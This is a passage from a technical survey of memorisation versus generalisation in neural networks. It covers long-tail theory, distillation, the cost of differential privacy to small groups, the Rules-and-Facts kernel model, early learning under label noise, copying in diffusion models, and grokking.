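Memorisation helped only networks whose structure let them reuse what they had memorised. The test used the same ten character images as the training set, so it measured recall and addition, not recognition of new drawings. Strong weight decay may also have affected the networks in other ways. Zhou and colleagues point out that memorisation can also hurt, for instance when a rare feature is mislabelled and the error carries over to every combination that includes it.

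### Larger models and distillation

If accuracy depended simply on memorising more, better models should have higher memorisation scores. Lukasik and colleagues summarise their experiments as showing that larger networks memorise most examples less. Their counts for CIFAR-100 are less one-sided. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.05, they found these patterns as the networks got deeper:

| Memorisation score | Share of training examples |
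|---|---|
| Rose, then fell | 31.6% |
| Stayed about the same | 24.3% |
| Rose | 17.5% |
| Fell | 14.5% |
| Other | 12.1% |

Together, the two groups that ended with a fall make up only 46 percent. The number of scores near 0 and the number near 1 also increased. On ImageNet, where the networks did not fit the training set completely, the average score rose with size throughout.

Falling memorisation scores are compatible with the long-tail argument, because a better network can predict more examples from the rest of the data without memorising them. The examples whose scores rose are harder to reconcile with it. Many were mislabelled or showed several objects, so memorising their labels may have done little to improve the larger networks' predictions.

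Distillation gives stronger evidence that networks memorise more than they need to. In distillation, a small "student" network trains on the output probabilities of a larger "teacher" instead of the original labels. Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation lowered the student's average memorisation score and its training accuracy, but raised its test accuracy. When the teacher had 110 layers and the student had 32, 97.2 percent of the examples with reduced scores were ones that larger networks memorise more than smaller networks do.

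The teacher had trained on the same examples as the student, so it had no extra data for detecting bad labels. The training set evidently contained some clues about which labels were not worth memorising, which counts against the strict form of the fourth premise. The result does not contradict Feldman's theorem, which compares learners with the best possible one and does not claim that everything an ordinary network memorises is useful.

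### The cost of differential privacy

Some training methods deliberately limit memorisation to protect the people whose data they use. A method $A$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $E$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in E] \; \leq \; e^{\epsilon} \Pr[A(S') \in E] + \delta$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, nobody can learn much about any one training example from the trained model. DP-SGD, the usual method for training neural networks with this guarantee, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a fixed length and adds random noise to each training step.

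Feldman's result needs only a weaker privacy guarantee, which protects one label against someone who sees one prediction. Suppose the rest of the data doesn't indicate which of ten labels an example has. A private learner can then fit that label with probability at most $e^{\epsilon}/10 + \delta$, which is about 27 percent for $\epsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the bound no longer rules out a perfect fit, so with ten labels it limits the learner only when the privacy setting is fairly strict.

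For $\epsilon = \ln 6 \approx 1.8$, ten labels and Zipf frequencies, Feldman calculates the following minimum costs:

| Subgroups | Training examples | Best achievable error | Error added by privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The first two rows could describe two populations in the same dataset, one with five times as many examples as the other. The smaller population would then lose more than twice as much accuracy under the same privacy guarantee. A population can also lose more accuracy because it is more varied, as the third row shows.

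Feldman cites experiments that show the same pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduces accuracy more for groups with less data, and Hooker and colleagues found that compressing networks reduced accuracy unevenly. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that DP-SGD's test error is much larger on the rare part of the data than overall, because shortening gradients and adding noise together make it harder to memorise informative rare examples.

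Better methods may narrow the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training, but they cannot close it on data like Feldman's. Brown and colleagues add that in their tasks, an accurate learner must keep the kind of information most likely to be sensitive, namely unique examples from small groups, including their peculiar details. Feldman suggests that developers could balance the accuracy losses across groups by using a different privacy parameter for each. Groups that lose the most accuracy would then get weaker protection, which is justified only if the gain in accuracy is worth the added risk to their privacy.

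## A solvable model of learning a rule while memorising exceptions

In Feldman's theory, memorising an example helps when a similar input comes up later. But some facts have to be memorised even though they don't help with anything else, such as the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes a task that requires both learning a rule and memorising facts like this, and calculates how well simple predictors can do at it. The idea came from a conversation between Zdeborová and ChatGPT-4o.

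Each of $n$ training inputs is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and $\alpha = n/d$ is the number of examples per dimension. A hidden list of weights $w_\star$ defines the rule:

$$y = \mathrm{sign}(w_\star \cdot x)$$

Each training label follows this rule with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is a fact, meaning that it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The learner sees all the inputs and labels, but not which labels are facts.

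Farné and colleagues then measure two errors for the same trained predictor. The rule error is the share of new inputs on which its output differs from the rule's. The recall error is the share of randomly labelled training inputs on which its output differs from the training label. Random guessing gives 50 percent on both.

### How facts differ from label noise

Half of the labels set by coin toss agree with the rule by chance, so a training set with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is indistinguishable from one with ordinary label noise in which 5 percent of the labels are flipped at random.

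With label noise, only the rule error counts, so forgetting the wrong labels doesn't hurt a predictor and often helps it. The Rules-and-Facts model also measures how well the predictor recalls the random labels. A predictor that used $w_\star$ exactly would have a rule error of zero but a recall error of 50 percent. Two methods that handle label noise equally well can therefore perform very differently in this model.

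### Why a linear model cannot do both

A linear predictor has one weight per dimension, and the same $d$ weights have to hold both the rule and the facts. Farné and colleagues give exact formulas for its errors when $n$ and $d$ are large. With the squared loss, no ridge penalty and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they give:

| Examples per dimension | Rule error | Recall error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 0% |
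| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2.2 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 7% | 47% |

The predictor fits every label when there is at most one training example per dimension. At exactly one example per dimension, it reaches the peak of double descent, and its predictions on new inputs are useless. With more examples, it can no longer fit every label. Its weights settle close to the rule, and its recall of the facts approaches chance.

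A ridge penalty only trades rule error against recall error. At 2.2 examples per dimension, the penalty that minimises the rule error lowers it from 22.9 to 20.8 percent but raises the recall error from 19.6 to 24.4 percent.

The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, is zero for examples that the predictor classifies correctly with a margin of at least 1. With this loss, a linear predictor can fit every label up to about 3.8 examples per dimension when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This is more than the two random labels per weight that it can fit, because most of the labels here follow a linear rule. But with either loss, Farné and colleagues found no penalty that made both errors reasonably low at once.

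### How a kernel divides the work

Kernel ridge regression can do much better. The kernels here depend only on the overlap $\rho = x \cdot x'/d$ between two inputs, and they include those of infinitely wide networks whose first layer is random and fixed. When $d$ is large, just two numbers determine how well such a kernel does on this task:

$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

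The simplest example is $K(\rho) = \mu_1^2 \rho + \mu_\star^2 \rho^2$. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and there are about 22,000 training examples. A new input typically overlaps with each of them by about 0.01, with a random sign. In the first term, these overlaps add up to about 1.5, enough to affect a prediction. The second term squares each overlap to about 0.0001, and the total is only a few hundredths. But if the input is a training example, its overlap with itself is 1, and the second term contributes its full $\mu_\star^2$.

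The first term therefore acts as a linear predictor, while the second affects the output almost only at the training inputs. *Just Interpolate* (Liang and Rakhlin, 2018) uses the same fact to explain why kernel methods can predict well without a penalty. The fact, which the paper credits to El Karoui, is that in high dimensions the table of similarities between training inputs is close to that of a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity matrix.

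For each training example $j$, kernel ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ solves

$$\underbrace{g(x_j)}_{\text{linear part}} + \; (\mu_\star^2 + \lambda)\, c_j = y_j$$

where $c_j$ is the example's coefficient. The linear part $g$ leaves an error of $y_j - g(x_j)$, and the storing part adds back $\mu_\star^2 c_j$, which is a share $\mu_\star^2/(\mu_\star^2 + \lambda)$ of that error. Without a penalty it adds back all of it, so the predictor recalls every label at any number of examples per dimension.

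In these equations, $g$ depends on $\lambda$ and $\mu_\star^2$ only through their sum, so the storing part acts on the rule as a built-in ridge penalty, as the weak directions do in linear regression. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls this "self-induced regularization". An explicit penalty and a built-in one have the same effect on predictions for new inputs, but the built-in one also lets the predictor store the facts.

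### The angle that achieves both

The best total penalty for the linear part follows from how much of the labels a linear function can explain. The labels have variance 1. A linear function can account for $2(1-\varepsilon)^2/\pi$ of this, and the rest acts as noise. Some of this noise comes from the random labels, and some from approximating a rule that jumps between $-1$ and $+1$ with a function that changes gradually. The best penalty is the ratio of the noise to the explained part:

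$$\frac{\lambda + \mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

Complete recall needs $\lambda = 0$, so the storing part has to supply the whole penalty. Farné and colleagues express the balance between the two parts as an angle $\gamma = \arctan(\mu_1/\mu_\star)$. The angle that combines complete recall with the lowest rule error is

$$\gamma^{\mathrm{opt}} = \arctan\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}\right]$$

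For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\pi/(2 \times 0.81)$ is 1.939. Subtracting 1 gives 0.939, and one over its square root is 1.032. The arctangent of 1.032 is 0.80 radians, or about 46 degrees, so the two parts should be almost equally strong.

- **Above this angle**, the storing part is too weak to supply the best penalty. Adding an explicit penalty restores the lowest rule error, but the predictor then forgets some facts.
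- **Below it**, the built-in penalty is already too strong for the rule. Any explicit penalty would make it stronger still, so the best choice is none. The predictor recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

The table shows the formulas' results for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.2 examples per dimension. Erf is a smooth S-shaped function that some networks use instead of ReLU.

| Predictor | Angle | Rule error, no penalty | Recall error, no penalty | Rule error, best penalty | Recall error, best penalty |
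|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.57 | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| Erf kernel | 1.27 | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU kernel | 1.03 | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Kernel at the best angle | 0.80 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Kernel at half that angle | 0.40 | 22.1% | 0% | 22.1% | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from having a storing part at all. Even the erf kernel, whose storing part is weak, recalls everything without a penalty, though this raises its rule error by 1.3 percentage points. The angle does not have to be exact either. The kernel for units that output only the sign of their input has an angle of 0.92, and with its best penalty still gets fewer than one fact in 100,000 wrong.

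The best angle depends on the share of facts but not on the amount of data. It falls from 0.92 when there are almost no facts to 0.41 when half the labels are random, because a noisier training set needs a stronger penalty. Someone choosing a kernel in advance would therefore need to know roughly what share of exceptions to expect.

Farné and colleagues found that their formulas agreed well with simulations in 3,000 dimensions. They also studied networks with a finite number of random features. These networks need enough features for complete recall, and their trade-off quickly approaches the kernel's as the number of features grows.

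### Limits of the theory

Even at the best angle, these predictors learn the rule slowly. For large $\alpha$, the rule error of kernel ridge regression is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \sqrt{\frac{R}{\alpha}}$$

where $R$ is the ratio of the noise to the explained part, which is 0.939 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The error is therefore proportional to $\alpha^{-1/2}$, whatever the kernel or penalty. The best possible learner, which knows how the data arise but not $w_\star$ or which labels are facts, has an error proportional to $\alpha^{-1}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with a kernel, but only twice as much with the best learner. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 examples per dimension, the two formulas give about 3.1 percent and 0.7 percent.

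Kernel ridge regression learns the rule at the same slow rate even when a penalty prevents it from memorising the facts, so memorising is not what slows it down. The squared loss is at least partly responsible, because a linear predictor trained with the hinge loss achieves the faster rate when there are no facts. When there are facts, though, Farné and colleagues find numerically that the rate for the hinge loss stays close to $\alpha^{-1/2}$, and they conjecture that no kernel or penalty improves on it.

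Learning the rule and recalling the facts also conflict slightly under the hinge loss. With the penalty that minimises rule error, the ReLU kernel's rule error falls to 20.3 percent in the setting of the table, compared with 20.8 percent for the squared loss and 20.1 percent for the best possible learner. But with that penalty, the predictor no longer recalls every fact. The hinge loss has no angle at which one predictor has both complete recall and the lowest rule error it can reach.

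Farné and colleagues ask whether any neural network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still recall the facts. An ordinary program could do both by looking up each input in a list of the training examples and applying the best learner's rule to any input not on the list. It is not known whether training can produce a single network that does this. They suggest that a wide two-layer network with a trainable first layer might, but nobody has been able to analyse one on this task.

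The division of the kernel also depends on high dimension. In a fixed dimension, more data brings the inputs closer together, and an ordinary kernel's storing part begins to affect predictions at neighbouring inputs. *Mind the spikes* (2023) avoids this with a kernel made of two parts, a smooth one for generalisation and a narrow spike for interpolation. It proves that with suitably chosen spikes, a kernel method can fit every noisy label while its error approaches the best achievable.

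### When an exception distorts the rule

The facts in this model are unrelated to one another, so they are easy to store separately. An exception that involves the same things as the rule can do more damage. Cheng and Lippl (2026) solved a model with such exceptions in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*.

Suppose nine teams are ranked from A to I. The learner sees that each team beats the one ranked just below it, with one exception added, that F beats D. This exception creates a loop, since D beats E and E beats F. The learner should remember the exception and still infer that C, which is above the loop, beats G, which is below it.

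Cheng and Lippl use a kernel that measures the similarity of two pairings only by how many teams they share. They prove that its prediction for a new pairing is the difference between two learned ranks, $r_j - r_k$. For a pairing in the training set, the prediction is

$$m \, y_{jk} + (1-m)(r_j - r_k)$$

where $y_{jk}$ is the training label and $m$ is between 0 and 1. Without a penalty $m$ is 1, provided the kernel represents pairings at least partly as wholes, and the model reproduces every label exactly. This is the same division as before, into a rule that applies everywhere and a correction that acts only on training examples.

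Here, however, the exception changes the rule, because its effect on the ranks spreads beyond the loop, lowering C and raising G. If the kernel represents pairings too much as wholes rather than team by team, the model wrongly predicts that G beats C. A strong penalty causes the same mistake and also stops the model from reproducing parts of the loop. The right penalty helps with the rule in Farné and colleagues' model, but in this one a penalty can harm both the rule and the exceptions.

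Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 language models on the same kind of task, using sports teams and poker hands. The models usually made correct inferences about items on the same side of the loop. They were much less consistent on the loop and on comparisons across it, and some did worse than chance. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final layer, strong enough penalties made the models systematically wrong about the equivalent of C against G, as the theory predicts.

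### Rules and facts in image networks

In both theories the features are fixed and training adjusts only how the predictor combines them, whereas ordinary networks also learn their features. To see what difference this makes, Farné and colleagues built a version of their task from CIFAR10. The rule is that cats have the label $+1$ and dogs $-1$, and the facts are cars with random labels.

They first used fixed Gaussian kernels and found a trade-off similar to the one in the theory. As with the hinge loss, the best kernel width for learning the rule differed from the best width when the predictor had to recall nearly everything. However, two kernels with the same $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ performed differently, so these two numbers do not fully determine how a kernel performs on real images.

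The main experiment used 6,144 training images, including 1,228 randomly labelled cars, and 2,000 test images of cats and dogs. The researchers trained a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network, each with about 2.74 million weights, without any penalty. They then removed each network's final layer, froze the rest, and fitted a new linear readout to its features with a range of ridge penalties. They repeated this with five random seeds. As a fixed-feature comparison, they used the untrained two-layer network's features.

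| Features | Readout without a penalty | Readout with the lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (untrained two-layer network) | Recalls the random labels | Forgets a substantial share of them |
| Learned by the two-layer network | Recalls the random labels | Recalls more than with fixed features, but not all |
| Learned by the four-layer network | Recalls all of them | Recalls all of them |

The four-layer network also had a much lower test error than the fixed features, so it learned the rule better while still memorising the facts. In this respect, its features behave like a kernel at the best angle.

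The experiment also suggests where the four-layer network stores the facts. Its readout uses only 432 features, and before training, those features were not enough to fit the random labels, even without a penalty. After training, a readout of the same size recalled all of the random labels. The layers below the readout must therefore have learned to arrange the images of cars by their arbitrary labels. In the kernel, by contrast, the features stay fixed and the coefficients of individual examples store the facts.

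The task is easier than the theoretical one because the images that need memorising are of cars, which a network can distinguish from cats and dogs by appearance. In the Gaussian model, an input gives no information about whether its label follows the rule. Using mislabelled images of cats would have been a closer test of the model.

Farné and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't explain how training produces such features or establish that depth alone causes the difference between the networks. The networks also differ in other ways. For example, the two-layer network first averages the picture over blocks of 8×8 pixels, losing detail that the four-layer network can use. The researchers also trained whole networks with weight decay and saw the same tendency, but several of the runs near the lowest test error had not converged. They conclude only that learned features can make both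 the rule and the individual facts available to the same linear readout.

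## Whether learning and memorising happen at different times in training

A network that learns both a rule and a set of exceptions may learn them at different times. If it learns the rule first, stopping training at the right moment yields the rule without the exceptions. Early experiments suggested that networks usually learn in this order, but researchers have since found networks that memorise their whole training set long before they learn the rule.

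### Shared patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR10, after replacing between 20 and 80 percent of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while the networks were still getting many training labels wrong, then fell as they fitted the remaining labels.

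In another experiment, they trained a network 100 times, each time from a new random start and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right in every run and many others wrong in every run, which suggests that some examples follow patterns that networks find quickly. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance.

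Regularisation widened the gap between learning real labels and memorising random ones. Arpit and colleagues trained one network on the real CIFAR10 labels and another on random labels for each of several regularisation methods, at many strengths. Ideally, a method would lower training accuracy on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the real ones. Dropout came closest, especially when combined with adversarial training, which also trains the network on slightly altered images that it gets wrong. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a large network could fit most random labels despite weight decay and dropout, because regularisation can slow memorisation without preventing it.

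Learning comes before memorising because the gradients of examples that share a pattern add up. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) analyses this for a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points. The difference between the predicted probability and the label scales each example's gradient. Suppose 80 of 100 labels are right, and the classifier gives every example's true class the same probability.

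| Probability of the true class | Error on each correct label | Error on each wrong label | Net push towards the shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 24 − 14 = 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 − 16 = 0 |

Each example also pushes the weights in its own direction, determined by what distinguishes it from the others. That push is only 0.5 at the start, compared with 30 for the shared pattern. But by the time the shared push has shrunk to zero, each wrongly labelled example still pushes with a strength of 0.8, and the classifier begins to fit the wrong labels one by one.

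Liu and colleagues proved that a classifier goes through two stages when the data form tight clusters and have slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples. It first gets better at predicting the true class, even for mislabelled examples, and eventually memorises every wrong label. They saw the same sequence in a ResNet-34 image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels flipped.

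But the order depends on the data. In Kou and colleagues' model of benign overfitting, the network learns the signal and memorises the noise at the same time throughout training. Together, $n$ examples push the network along a shared direction $\mu$ with a strength proportional to $n\|\mu\|^2$, while each example pushes it along its own noise with a strength proportional to $\sigma^2 d$, the noise variance times the number of dimensions. The shared push is larger in Liu and colleagues' clusters. Kou and colleagues assume so many dimensions that the noise push is larger, so the network has no early period in which it learns only the signal.

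### Preserving the early predictions

Early-learning regularisation, the method that Liu and colleagues built on this analysis, uses the network's own early predictions to resist wrong labels. For each training example $i$, it keeps a running average $t_i$ of the class probabilities $p_i$ that the network has predicted so far. It then adds a term to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} \log\left(1 - p_i \cdot t_i\right)$$

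The new term falls as the current prediction agrees more closely with the average of the earlier ones. Suppose there are two classes, $\lambda = 2$, and both the current prediction and the earlier average give a photograph of a cat a 0.9 probability of showing a cat. If the photograph is mislabelled "dog", the usual loss pushes the cat score down with a strength of 0.9, but the new term pushes it up with a strength of 0.8, leaving a downward push of 0.1. If the label is "cat", the usual loss pushes the score up with a strength of 0.1, and the new term raises this to 0.9. Correctly labelled examples therefore continue to dominate the gradient after the network has learned them.

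| Training data | Test accuracy, usual loss | Test accuracy, early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% label noise | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% label noise | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% label noise | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% label noise | 18.1% | 29.8% |
| Clothing1M, about 38.5% wrong labels | 69.1% | 72.9% |

The gain was smallest on Clothing1M, a collection of a million pictures from shopping websites. It is the only dataset in the table with naturally occurring label errors.

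### Why large two-layer networks overfit late

In some networks the gap between learning and memorising grows with the size of the network. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and each $w_i$ has length 1. In the main case, the target function depends on a single hidden direction $u$ of the $d$-dimensional input, and the labels are $\varphi(u \cdot x)$ plus noise. Training minimises the squared error with infinitesimally small steps. The number of examples $n$ grows in proportion to $md$, so a wider network also has more data to fit.

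If the outer weights $a_i$ start at a fixed size that doesn't depend on $m$, training has three stages:

| Training time | What the network does | Training and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | Finds the direction $u$ | Fall together |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Changes slowly | Remain close |
| Of order $m$ and above | Fits the noise and loses $u$ | Training error falls to zero, test error rises |

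The length of the gap between learning and memorising depends on the outer weights. Peter Bartlett proved that a network of this kind can fit noise only if the average size of its outer weights is at least proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. The network can learn the target function without outer weights that large. Once it has done so, they grow at a rate of only about $1/m$, so the network changes little until the time is of order $m$. The outer weights then reach the size needed to fit noise. The rest of the network adjusts quickly to their current size, so the error at any moment is about what it would be if the outer weights had been fixed at that size.

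Overfitting here destroys some of what the network has learned. The hidden units turn away from $u$ until their overlap with it is only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the network ends up predicting no better than a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". In the simplest case, test error approaches the best achievable level at the end of the first stage, so that is the best time to stop training.

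The starting weights can remove the gap between the time of learning and the time of memorising. If the outer weights start out proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ and large enough, the network fits the noise at a time of order 1 and learns $u$ only partly or not at all.

Most of this analysis uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Its predictions still matched simulations of actual networks trained by SGD. Montanari and Urbani also proved, for small starting weights, that the difference between training and test error stays small while training time is well below $m^{1/4}$. The proof confirms that, in their setting, wider networks overfit later, but it is far from showing that the delay is proportional to $m$.

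### When diffusion models begin to copy

The two timescales are easy to see in diffusion models, which generate images, because a model that has memorised its training images generates copies of them. During training, the model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A model that minimised the training loss exactly would only reproduce images from the training set. A model that creates new images must therefore have stopped short of that minimum, or be unable to represent the function that reaches it.

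Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale face photographs from the CelebA collection. The main model had 4 million weights. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with the training set. They counted an image as copied if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest.

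Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began only after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 2.5 million for 8,192. Between these times, the models produced good faces without copying any training images. By these figures, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before it had learned to generate well.

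Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before copying grew in proportion to the number of training images, even when the model saw each image equally often whatever the size of the set. They ensured this by using the whole training set at every step, which tested whether copying comes later in larger sets because each image is seen less often. Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time to produce good images and the time to start copying.

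A solvable model gives the same two timescales. The data are $n$ Gaussian points in $d$ dimensions, and the network has $p$ random features, of which training adjusts only the output weights. Along each of certain directions in the space of weights, the error then shrinks independently of the others. The time this takes is

$$\tau = \frac{p/d}{\Delta \, \lambda}$$

where $\Delta$ is the variance of the added noise, and $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the features vary in that direction. When there are many more features than examples, the eigenvalues that matter fall into two groups:

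- **Large eigenvalues**, of order $p/d$, belong to directions that capture the overall distribution. Dividing by them cancels the factor $p/d$, so the time doesn't depend on $n$.
- **Small eigenvalues**, of about $v^2 p/n$ when the added noise is weak, belong to directions that fit the particular sample. Here $v^2$ depends on the activation function and the noise level. The time is about $n/(d \Delta v^2)$, which is proportional to the number of examples.

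If $n$ exceeds $p$, the model cannot memorise its training set however long it trains, although it still overfits somewhat. Limited capacity and limited training time can therefore each prevent a diffusion model from copying its training data.

The face experiments trained models of 1 to 16 million weights with SGD, whereas most diffusion models are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On synthetic data, Adam produced the same two timescales in far fewer steps. Models trained on large datasets can still copy, and Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images.

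### Grokking

In arithmetic tasks, a network can memorise the training set before it learns the target function. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where answers wrap around to stay between 0 and 96. They represented each number as a separate symbol, so the network had no information about a number's size or neighbours. They trained the network on half of the possible equations.

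The network fitted the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the held-out half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to reach almost perfect accuracy there. Power and colleagues named this late improvement "grokking". The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. In a task on combining permutations, when the training set contained 25 to 30 percent of the equations, removing 1 percent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose closer together.

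In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that it adds numbers by rotation. In the simplest version, the network represents each number $a$ as a turn of $a/113$ of a circle. To add 100 and 50, it combines the two turns into a turn of $150/113$, which ends in the same direction as a turn of $37/113$ and so gives the correct answer, 37.

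The trained network does this at five speeds at once, turning $k$ times as fast for $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

with a positive weight $\alpha_k$ for each speed. If all five weights are 1, the correct answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. The number next to it scores about −2. A single slow rotation would give these two answers almost identical scores.

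Nanda and colleagues used these key frequencies to measure the rule and the memorised content separately throughout training. They removed everything except the key frequencies from the network's output to see how well the rule worked on its own, and removed only the key frequencies to see how much of the training set the network could still fit without the rule.

| Phase | Steps | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them | Test loss |
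|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds the rule gradually while its test accuracy remains poor. Accuracy jumps only when the memorised content disappears and stops interfering with the rule on new inputs. The same weights contain both the rule and the memorised content for thousands of steps, so even a sharp jump in test accuracy does not mean that learning and memorising happen at separate times.

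### Why weight decay can favour the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason for the switch from memorising to the general rule. A network can lower its training loss by making its correct answers more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. If two mechanisms both fit the training set, the loss is lower when the network relies more on the one that produces confident answers with smaller weights. The paper calls this mechanism more efficient. Grokking occurs if the general rule is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn.

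Whether learning the rule or memorising is more efficient depends on the amount of data. The rule already covers any new example, so the weights it needs stay the same size, while memorising needs larger weights with each example. There should therefore be a critical training set size at which both need equally large weights, and below which weight decay favours memorising.

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to measure the weight norm needed for memorising, and found that it rose with the number of examples, as predicted, while the norm needed for the rule did not. They then took networks that had learned the rule from the full dataset and continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, although every remaining example still followed the rule. The drop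 occurred at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay. This "ungrokking" is good evidence for the theory, because few other explanations of grokking predict it.

They also looked for networks that would end up with a mixture when the training set was near the critical size. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83 percent. Many other runs paused at a middling level and then learned the rule fully, so longer training might have changed some of the six as well.

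The theory's main weakness is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' division experiment. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also tends toward efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does.

### Later tests of the explanation

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) gives further counterexamples, in which networks grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while the overall size of their weights increased throughout training. Grokking therefore doesn't require the weights to shrink overall. These results rule out weight decay as the general cause of grokking, though the efficiency theory could still hold where weight decay is present.

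Weight decay affects when generalisation begins. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked. The time until generalisation began was proportional to the strength of weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay shortened it by about 36 percent. Doubling the share of possible examples in the training set had a larger effect, cutting the time by more than half. Larger networks did not generalise sooner. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) added wrong labels to arithmetic tasks and found that networks grokked faster when fewer labels were wrong. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking in networks trained with AdamW or Muon, but not clearly in those trained with Adam.

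It is less clear whether a network needs weight decay to keep the rule. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay from a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task, and its test accuracy stayed high. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the solution but doesn't produce generalisation. The experiment supports only part of this, because it began after the network had generalised and so couldn't show what had led it to do so. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained a network without weight decay from the start and found that its test accuracy rose but eventually collapsed. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy stayed near its peak for a long time.

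*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) may reconcile some of these findings. It divides training into a memorisation phase and two generalisation phases. In the first generalisation phase, weight decay and reducing the training loss both help to form the rule. In the second, mainly weight decay slowly raises test accuracy to nearly perfect. If reducing the loss helps to form the rule, some networks could plausibly grok without weight decay, only more slowly.

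Nobody can yet reliably predict when a network will grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested whether grokking begins at the model size where memorising takes as long as generalising. When the researchers varied weight decay, the predicted and observed sizes differed significantly, and most settings had too few usable results for a firm conclusion.

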